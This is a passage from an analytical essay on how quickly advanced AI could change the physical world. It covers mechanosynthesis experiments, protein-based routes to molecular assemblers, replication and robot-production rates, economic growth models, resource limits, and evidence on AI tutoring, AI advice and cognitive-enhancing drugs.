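CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now done some of the missing experiments. Its researchers stand tall molecules on a surface and lower a flat silicon chip onto one of them, rather than lowering a sharp needle onto a surface. The molecule is the tool, and it carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. A voltage pulse removes the iodine, and the chip then moves down in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the chip moves back up, the carbon pair usually comes away with it.

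*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers placed single pairs of carbon atoms correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X, and added a second pair to one already on the chip, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Success rates for the more complicated patterns ranged from 84% to 97%.

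These experiments contradict Smalley's prediction that pressing molecules together would mostly give the wrong reaction. The right reaction happened more than nine times in ten, without a liquid or an enzyme. His sticky fingers problem was real, but it depended on the design of the tool. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom off the chip instead. The researchers then replaced a germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, so that the tool gripped the pair more firmly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin.

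Smalley's list is still short, however. The experiments add carbon pairs and remove single atoms, and no structure took more than a few dozen steps. At a 93% success rate per step, fewer than one object in a thousand would get through 100 steps without an error. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. A machine of a billion atoms would need a failure rate nearer one in a billion, or a way to find and repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

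Machines that copy themselves are even further off. Each tool molecule delivers its carbon only once, and the researchers then move the chip to a new molecule. Chemists make these tools by ordinary synthesis, and the microscope that moves the chip is vastly larger than anything it builds. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) described the field as in its early stages, and that is still a fair description two years later.

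### The mail-order route, step by step

The 2001 scenario starts with proteins, which fold into precise shapes by themselves, and does not use microscopes. Drexler favoured a similar route in 2003. Simple molecular machines would first self-assemble in a liquid. These would give some control over where reactions happen, which would make it possible to build better machines.

Yudkowsky named predicting a protein's shape as the obstacle, and AI has largely removed it. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold is less reliable at predicting how a protein moves, which matters a good deal for a molecular machine.

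Designing new proteins has advanced almost as far. David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed one with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, and since 2023 AI programs such as the group's RFdiffusion have made this fairly routine. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators. But many designs still fail when someone makes them. In 2023 the group reported that about one in five of its designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target worked. At that rate, a machine with ten different parts would almost never work on the first try. Ordering 20 versions of each part would give an 89% chance of having at least one working version of all ten, but someone would still have to test the 200 proteins to find the working ones.

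Ordering DNA is at least as easy as it was in 2001. Companies ship short genes within days, and laboratory kits make protein from DNA in hours, though someone has to unpack and mix the materials.

The proteins could in principle assemble into a machine, since natural proteins do. The bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, and the National Research Council notes that these can assemble themselves in a test tube. It also explains that larger machines are harder to make this way because simple self-assembly can't correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with every part. If each part goes in correctly 99% of the time, 58% of machines with 55 parts come out right, but fewer than 1% of machines with 500 parts do. Designed machines are much simpler so far. In 2022 Baker's group reported proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring, but nothing drives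 the axle to turn.

The last step, in which the protein machine builds a better one out of harder materials, is the least developed. Drexler has sketched a 3D printer made of biological molecules, with a head that moves in steps of about a nanometre, controlled by light signals. According to Open Philanthropy, he acknowledges that its parts would be too flexible, and would jiggle too much with heat, to place small molecules accurately. *Nanosystems* calls for precision of about 0.1 nanometres, ten times finer than the printer's steps. Richard Jones, a physicist who also prefers the biological route, told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, although he could not rule it out.

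People have had good predictions of protein shapes for six years, good design programs for three, and mail-order DNA throughout, but nobody has built an assembler. Folding was clearly not the only hard part, as the 2001 post implied. It is less clear what this shows about a superintelligence, because today's designers are people using specialised programs, and most of them want medicines or enzymes. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* finds relatively little investment in the technology. In 2015 Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix thought developing it might take less than a decade with substantial funding and agreement on how to proceed. The decade has passed, but neither condition was met, so their estimate remains untested.

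A superintelligence would still have to do several things nobody has done. Three or four days leave time for only one delivery, so every part would have to work the first time, including the parts of the second, harder machine. If the work took 20 rounds of design, delivery and testing at four days each, it would take 80 days, which is much longer than the 2001 timetable but still fast. The evidence so far isn't enough to estimate how many rounds it would need, and 20 may be far too few.

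### How fast living things copy themselves

Molecular machines can copy themselves, since every bacterium is one that does. But being small doesn't guarantee that they copy themselves quickly. The fastest bacteria double in about 500 seconds, while in extreme environments doubling can take more than a thousand years, almost a hundred million times as long.

Small machines still have two advantages. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke in a millionth of the time, so Drexler expects a factory's output per kilogram to rise as its parts shrink. Small objects also have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in materials faster.

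In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use animals to estimate how far an industrial explosion could go, meaning the accelerating growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. They expect three stages: people working under AI direction, then fully automatic robot factories, then nanotechnology once larger robots have reached their limits. They allow that AI might develop nanotechnology sooner.

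Bacteria double quickly, but they may be too simple to build an economy, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. A pair of fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks, and treat this as an upper limit on speed.

One weakness of the comparison is that flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins that other organisms have already made, whereas machines replacing an economy would have to start from rock, air and sunlight. Plants and algae are a closer match. Some algae double in a couple of hours in good conditions, and duckweed, a small floating plant, typically takes one to five days. But no plant can make a motor or a computer chip. Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from how costs fall as industries grow,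 but their results range from a few days to less than a second, so that method does little to narrow the answer.

Energy sets a firmer limit. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), studies how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If this payback time is P days, the system takes at least 0.69 × P days to double, even if nothing else limits its growth.

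In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs a solar panel that is little more than plastic film and has to last only a year. One square metre weighs 100 grams, takes about 4 million joules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. Adding batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises that time to about ten days. With the factories and their construction delays included, the shortest doubling time is 16 days. Across all his designs, it stays between about ten days and a month.

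These designs don't use nanotechnology, but Binder argues that nanotechnology would face the same physical limits. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy any battery can store, and a wire needs a certain amount of metal no matter how small the machines that made it. An economy that stores power overnight and sends it long distances would still take weeks to double. He cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if all the work happened where the sunlight fell.

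The reason is that the sunlight a layer of machines receives depends on its area, while the energy it needs to double depends on its mass. At 40 watts per square metre, machines that need as much energy per gram as growing bacteria can add about 350 grams per square metre each day. A layer of 350 grams per square metre can therefore double in a day, but one of 3.5 kilograms per square metre takes ten days. These limits come from the energy supply. No known law requires faster copying to waste more heat. Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that no such law can exist, though readers of a 2013 paper by the physicist Jeremy England often inferred one from it.

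| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Time for one gram to become a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | about 500 seconds | under 6 hours |
| Drexler's *Nanosystems* | under 10,000 seconds | under 5 days |
| Fruit flies | about a day | about 40 days |
| Binder's solar designs | 10 days to a month | 13 months to over 3 years |
| Rats | about 6 weeks | over 4 years |

The figures in the first two rows can't hold up to a million tonnes on sunlight alone, because the machines would have to lie in an extremely thin layer over an enormous area. The figures could hold for longer if the machines ran on concentrated fuel such as oil.

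Some uses need far less than a full assembler. Smalley's limit on what machines can make in water rules out radios and lasers but not most medicines. A superintelligence could redesign yeast or bacteria, which already copy themselves, to produce a drug without building an assembler, but it would still have to show that the drug worked.

For products that do need an assembler, the 2001 posts gave no estimate of how long it would take to make enough. One kilogram for everyone on Earth comes to about 8 million tonnes. A first machine with the mass of a bacterium, a trillionth of a gram, would have to double 83 times to reach that total. This would take less than ten days at the rate in *Nanosystems*, about twelve weeks at one doubling a day, and nearly fourteen months at five days per doubling, which is roughly the fastest rate that Binder's energy limits clearly leave open.

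## How fast robots and factories could multiply

If nobody can build molecular machines, ordinary factories will have to make whatever a superintelligence invents. People run those factories, so building twice as many would achieve little without twice as many workers. Robots could change this because they can work in the factories that make robots, but very few capable robots exist today.

### The first few million robots

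*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

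Humanoids are the obvious replacement for factory workers because they could use tools and workplaces designed for people. Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because the numbers are tiny and most customers bought the robots for research or marketing. Few of the robots could do much useful work.

Humanoid robot shipments have continued to grow rapidly in 2026, although counts differ. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide totals of 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 from a third, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at over 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which also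 describes robots on trial factory lines. Even the lowest count is higher than Denain and Rivière's figure for all of 2025. Still, AgiBot, the largest maker, had built only 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making money and demand practically unlimited. The closest precedents are wartime production surges. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year, but building the industry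 from almost nothing still took four years. If demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, growth at wartime rates would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The need for factories and parts makes that pace hard to reach. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These requirements are large but not extraordinary, so the main obstacle is the initial wait for factories.

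The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including six of a type called planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year if no other product used them. Makers can expand output fairly easily, since reducers don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision that computer chips do. But more dexterous robots would need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

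Given these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots. A superintelligence could presumably organise the expansion better, but it would still have to wait for the first factories to be built.

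Three million robots a year would by themselves add little to the world's labor. A robot that worked around the clock would put in 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time worker. If it also worked as quickly and as well as a person, a year's production would replace about 13 million workers, or less than half a percent of the world's workforce.

### People working under AI direction

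The industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe could start without robots, because in its first stage AI directs human workers. A worker wears a camera and a microphone, and an AI watches the job and gives advice during it. AI also uses the recordings to improve whole factories and to coordinate many people on complicated projects. This stage needs little new equipment, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and instruction.

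Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect by multiplying three gains. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the best would roughly double output, bringing ordinary firms closer to the best would triple it, and moving office workers who had lost their jobs to AI into manual work would double it again. They round the product, twelve, down to ten and think this tenfold rise could happen within a few years.

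That is probably too high. The threefold gain from better firms assumes that the average firm could match a firm two standard deviations above it, roughly in the top 2%. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder looked at similar data and found that a factory at the 90th percentile typically gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one, and that AI could close about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from things like location, pricing and errors in the data. This suggests a gain nearer 20% than 200%, which would cut the total from twelvefold to about fivefold.

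Doubling the manual workforce would also be difficult, because most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, and at least one office worker would have to be willing to switch for each of them. More importantly, a welder who works twice as fast needs twice as much steel. A tenfold rise in physical output would need far more steel and electricity, and those industries can't expand tenfold in a few years just because AI gives their staff better instructions. AI direction could still raise output quickly where poor organisation limits it. It could also help people build the first robot factories, which may be its most important effect.

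### Factories that build factories

In the second stage, robots replace the people. A large collection of machines makes parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce the whole collection, including its factories, without any single robot having to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots would at first double in about a year, though they give "a few years" at the end of their appendix. For comparison, the world's most recent doubling of robots took six years, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years for a time.

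Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled one to ten times. They guess that robots would double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take about five years and five months, compared with ten years at a constant rate. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, ten doublings would take about two years.

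So this acceleration matters very little in the first few months but a great deal in the second half of a decade. It may also be weaker than calculated. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy cost data for robots, and point out that if another necessary kind of equipment got cheaper more slowly, it would hold back everything else.

### Binder's calculation

A growth estimate based on robots alone can easily miss such equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a method that covers the whole economy. It assumes that AI can do the intellectual work people do, but that AI doesn't become superintelligent and nobody invents any other technology.

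He expects such an AI to be able to do physical work too. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. The hardware for skilled work therefore exists, and an AI that could do every remote job could operate it. Robots also needn't be expensive. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

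To estimate how fast an economy could grow if it manufactured its own workers, Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For example, they show how many dollars' worth of aluminium go into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, with an error of a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe about 400 industries in 2017.

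The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. An example with two industries, steel and machines, shows the idea. Robots do all the work and nobody consumes anything. Each new machine takes 10 tonnes of steel. A machine in the steel industry makes 20 tonnes a year, and a machine in the machine industry turns steel into two new machines a year. If K is the total number of machines and m is the number built each year, then:

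machines needed to make the steel = 10m / 20 = m/2

machines needed to build the new machines = m/2

K = m/2 + m/2 = m

The economy therefore builds machines at a yearly rate equal to the number it already has, so its growth rate, m/K, is 1 per year. It doubles in (ln 2)/1 = 0.69 years, or a little over eight months, rather than a full year because new machines immediately start making more. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the growth rate would be 0.9 per year and doubling would take about nine months.

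This maximum requires exactly half the machines to be in each industry. With 60% of them in steel, unused steel would pile up, and the other 40% would build only 0.8 new machines a year for every machine in the economy. Von Neumann's method finds the best mix for any number of industries, in which all of them grow at the same rate and nothing goes to waste. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment and buildings needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the only value of g that satisfies this equation with positive output in every industry.

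Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives Binder's results for the American tables. The rows below add costs one at a time, and the columns show how intensively factories use their equipment.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at present hours | With round-the-clock shifts | With no downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| + the cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
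| + dearer mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| + delays in construction and delivery | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two columns, so its output would double about once a year. Calculations for other rich countries give similar rates. If robots and the computing they need were ten times as expensive, output would still double about every two years at present working hours.

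Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing far more would be pointless without workers to staff the extra factories. Robots could staff them, but people would still want to consume some of the output. Binder calculates that if half of all output went to people, the economy would double every 20 months. This is a reasonable middle figure, since halving the growth rates in the bottom row of the table gives doubling times of about 18 months with no downtime and 28 months with round-the-clock shifts.

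A reader of the series asked who would buy all these goods, since people can only use so many cars. Binder's main answer is that governments might keep investing to compete with each other. If two countries start out equal and can each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. However, an arms race can absorb any amount of production without raising living standards.

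The calculation may be too cautious about how much production methods could change. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery because labour was expensive. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers but less equipment per tonne of steel, so it might be the better design if robots were cheap. Factories without people could also do without offices, driver's cabs and personnel departments. And if the economy doubles every year, there is little reason to build a machine that lasts thirty years. Binder estimates that such changes would allow a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

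These figures are less certain because they assume that factories can mix methods from different decades and that cheaper machines will last long enough. Shrinking the machines might shorten the doubling time further, since many industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale. One reader's cruder estimate for a self-copying machine shop gave a doubling time of about five weeks with everything at a fifth of its normal size. That is still far slower than the replication in days claimed for some molecular designs.

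### Construction delays

An economy could double in little more than a year even if its factories take two years to build, because many factories are under construction at once and builders commit materials gradually. Materials for a two-year project wait about a year on average before they are put to use. With round-the-clock shifts and a five-week wait for equipment, a one-year delay for buildings lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 14.

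Delays matter much more to an economy that would otherwise grow very fast. In a simplified economy with one industry, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = k × e^(−gL)

where k is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years. If k is 1, a one-year delay raises the doubling time from about 8 months to 15. If machines become ten times as productive, so that k is 10, the economy would double in 25 days without a delay but takes nearly five months with one. Most of the benefit of better machines disappears while they wait for a building. A superintelligence that wanted industry to double in weeks would therefore have to cut construction times as well, and not just design better machines.

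Factory construction could speed up somewhat. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could put up large industrial buildings in three to six months. But robot crews would still have to wait for concrete to harden, and new chip factories would still need time to get their processes working.

### Energy and metals

Oil would be the first resource to run short. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion more are recoverable. The full version of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 1, estimates that building and running a second economy the size of today's with present methods would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels. An economy five times today's size would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than remains. Natural gas would last longer, and there is enough coal for almost any amount of growth, but burning coal on that scale would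 be catastrophic for the climate.

Electricity can replace most of these fuels, but growth would be slower. Assuming round-the-clock shifts and ignoring construction delays, Binder finds that the economy doubles in about 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 on nuclear power, and 18 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Another reader objected that four hours is far too little storage for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed, so a mostly solar economy would take even longer to double.

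Solar power limits how fast an economy restricted to present technology could grow. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a power industry built from today's panels takes about 1.6 years to produce enough electricity to replace itself, counting everything in its supply chain. The equivalent time for a steel industry is less than three weeks. The plastic-film panels in Binder's advanced designs would largely remove this limit, but such an economy couldn't rely on them because they depend on materials that nobody yet manufactures on a large scale.

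Most metals are less of a problem. Iron is abundant, and mining makes up about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mining costs has little effect on growth. Copper is probably the most important exception. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Copper ores contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contain 0.5% now. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be digging ore that contains about 0.15%.

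That is close to the grade of about 0.1% below which copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock and take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium wire has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Some rarer metals have poorer substitutes. For example, the magnets in high-performance motors use dysprosium, and getting enough of it for five to ten times as many magnets could mean processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Robots could use motors without dysprosium, but these perform less well.

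None of these shortages would stop growth at the start. The larger uncertainty is complicated products such as chips, whose production delays already limit AI research. A reader argued that chipmaking might hold back the whole expansion. Binder doubts this because chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but he said he had not investigated the question in detail.

### Tasks that resist automation

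Everything so far assumes that robots can do every job in industry. Binder argues that a few exceptions would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

This argument is right about how large the economy could eventually become, but it may be wrong about how quickly. Suppose only people could inspect the welds on high-pressure pipes, and an inspector needed three years of training. Industry would need twice as many trained inspectors to double in its first year, and even if millions of former drivers enrolled immediately, they would not be ready in time. Moving the most skilled people into the jobs that still need humans would help. Lowering the inspection standard would also help, but it has obvious dangers.

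The calculation only requires robots to do construction, machining and assembly, the work that builds more robots and factories. Robots that couldn't replace doctors or babysitters could multiply just as fast, but living standards would rise less, because people want medical care and childcare as well as goods.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to very fast growth, including production bottlenecks, regulation and the pace of automation. They concluded that, if AI can broadly replace human labour, these objections did not decisively rule out growth at about ten times the world economy's current rate of roughly 3% a year. At 30% a year, the economy would double in a little over two and a half years, slightly slower than Binder's economy when people consume half the output. Binder also expects regulation to slow growth without stopping it, because any country that allowed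 the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

### Why the first doubling is slow

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and no country does. To reach that mix, the United States would have to raise machinery from about 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to 20%, and metals from less than 1% to nearly 7%.

The two-industry example shows why this takes time. Suppose 90 of its 100 machines are furnaces that can only make steel, and the other 10 build new machines, at a rate of only 20 a year at first. The best plan is to use every new machine to build others until there are as many builders as furnaces. Even so, the total number of machines takes more than 14 months to double, and each later doubling takes just over eight months.

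In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how fast 71 American industries could grow. He calculates the investment plan that gives the fastest growth while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In this plan, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder uses them as a measure of the whole economy.

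Utilities take 2.4 years to double with round-the-clock shifts, no construction delays and as much reinvestment as possible. With a half-year construction delay and half of output going to people, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder thinks the first doubling will most likely take four to five years. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save at most a few months, because most buildings are in use and materials from houses wouldn't help much in building factories.

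The real transition could be slower than the model predicts, because the model assumes a perfect planner and fully capable robots from the first day, while real investors hesitate and real robot factories start with faults. It could also be faster, because companies may expand their factories and power supplies before AI can do every job, as they are already doing for data centres. The predicted number of robots is at least believable, since it passes 20 million after about four years, which Binder finds broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's more optimistic production figures.

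During this build-out, people might not feel richer. Investors would outbid households for machinery, materials and construction workers, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Factories might hire more people until there were enough robots to replace them.

### Ten times today's output

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output. Ten is a little over three doublings:

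log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3

3.3 × 20 months ≈ 66 months, or five and a half years

That minimum assumes the build-out is over and every doubling takes 20 months. Starting from today's economy, the first doubling takes four to five years and the remaining 2.3 doublings take nearly four years, for a total of eight or nine years. Binder says "within a decade or so of full automation".

This could take longer if half of output still went into new factories at the end. People consume four-fifths of output now, so raising their consumption tenfold would then require a sixteenfold increase in output, or four doublings. Growth could also be slower. An economy that ran on today's solar panels and consumed half its output would double only about every three years, so even a tenfold increase in output would take at least ten years.

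Better methods could make this timeline much shorter. If the economy doubled every eight months while people consumed half of its output, the last 2.3 doublings would take about a year and a half. The first doubling would probably still add a few years, unless a superintelligence found a much quicker way to build power stations and factories. Ordinary industry could therefore transform the world within a decade of full automation, but it could not make everyone rich within days or months.

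Many useful products don't need an industrial explosion, though. Manufacturers already produce about 7 billion cameras a year, nearly one for every person on Earth. If a superintelligence designed an equally small medical sensor with similar parts, existing factories could probably make one for everybody within a year or two, though not everybody would necessarily receive one. Houses, power stations and hospitals for eight billion people would take longer, because the world would first have to build the industry to make them.

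## Ways an AI could make people smarter

In hopeful versions of the fast scenario, the AI makes everyone else smarter too, and billions of smarter people then remove any remaining obstacles, such as slow factories and cautious institutions. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of AI making people smarter in a 2007 talk. He asked whether an AI with nanotechnology would feed the hungry, heal the sick, help us become smarter or instantly wipe out the human species, and answered that it probably depends on the AI. He also described a feedback loop that needs no seed AI, in which people with brain-computer interfaces use their improved intelligence to design better interfaces.

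That loop would be slow. Its speed depends on the delay between rounds, as in Fermi's reactor, and it takes years to build a new interface, test it on people and fit it to the engineers who will design the next one.

It is also unclear which obstacles smarter people would remove. Once a superintelligence exists, somewhat smarter people are unlikely to design a better factory than it can, and they can't make concrete harden faster. They could help with human obstacles, such as bad decisions or a poor understanding of what the AI is offering. But this help would be limited, because political disagreements often come from people wanting different things rather than from stupidity.

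### Advice from an AI

An AI adviser can improve what people achieve without improving their own ability, just as a calculator lets someone multiply eight-digit numbers without getting better at arithmetic. That is often enough, as when a farmer only needs to know what is killing the tomatoes. But people's own ability still matters when they have to judge the advice or carry it out themselves.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus without human guidance. All of them could use the Internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks,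 compared with five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference.

AI did help with parts of the work. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the procedures. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show the physical technique. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result.

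Advice from an AI is the quickest way to make people smarter, because it can reach anyone with a phone and an internet connection and requires no surgery or new drugs.

### Whether the skill stays

An AI tutor is meant to improve the pupil's own ability. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Some pupils chatted with human tutors about their mathematics, while others received messages drafted by an AI trained for teaching and checked by human tutors. Pupils with the AI's help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. With so few pupils, the gap may be due to chance, but the AI did at least as well as the human tutors and could teach far more pupils at once. Trials in ordinary schools are still rare. *Evaluating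 AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor for school science and calls the evidence in that subject comparatively sparse.

Most people who use AI for schoolwork use a chatbot that will do the exercise for them, not a tutor of this kind, and several studies have found that they learn less. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading tasks. Those who had an AI did better while they had it, but after the experimenters took it away, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used one.

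*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed mathematics students over a longer period. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores on those problems seemed to rise in unsupervised work but fell in supervised tests. Other changes over the same years could have affected the results, though it would be odd for something else to raise unsupervised scores and lower supervised ones. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the largest study, in which Strömberg and colleagues studied 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. Homework marks rose after pupils took up AI, while closed-book exam marks fell.

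*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a more positive result. Among people with little education, those who had used AI to diagnose a problem did slightly better when they later answered questions about it without the AI, and nobody did worse, whatever their education. But the questions came straight after the task and covered the same material, so they may have measured memory of the AI's answer. The mixed findings would make sense if the effect depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. That would also fit an earlier experiment with GPT-4, in which pupils who practised with the plain chatbot later did worse on their own, and a version designed to guide them reduced the harm.

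Even an excellent AI tutor would be limited by how fast people can learn. If students learned twice as fast with it, twelve years of school would still take six. It might also raise general ability a little, since each extra year of schooling seems to add one to five IQ points. The benefit to the world would be large, but it would not arrive within months.

### Drugs

A pill would be the easiest physical enhancement to distribute, but existing pills do little. Methylphenidate and modafinil raise the levels of signalling chemicals such as dopamine, which mainly helps people stay alert and pay attention. Across trials in healthy, rested adults, methylphenidate improved test performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about an eighth. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these gains would be about three points and two points.

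Simple drugs may not raise intelligence much, because if a small change in brain chemistry made people much smarter without drawbacks, it would probably have spread through natural selection already. This argument doesn't rule out changes whose drawbacks mattered more in the past. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a brain that used even more could have done more harm than good when people were short of food, but be worth having now.

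The most successful chemical for raising intelligence so far is iodine, which a growing brain needs. Salt producers in Switzerland and the United States began adding it to salt in the 1920s, and iodised salt now reaches nearly nine in ten households worldwide. Where the shortage is severe, added iodine can prevent a loss of around ten IQ points. But it corrects a deficiency rather than raising intelligence above its normal level, and it helps most before birth and in early childhood.

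A superintelligence might design a drug that improves thinking far more than existing ones do. Tests of memory and reasoning could show within weeks whether it worked. Its safety would take longer to establish, because billions of healthy people would be taking it for decades, and a harm that appeared only after ten years would be a catastrophe.

### Selecting and editing genes

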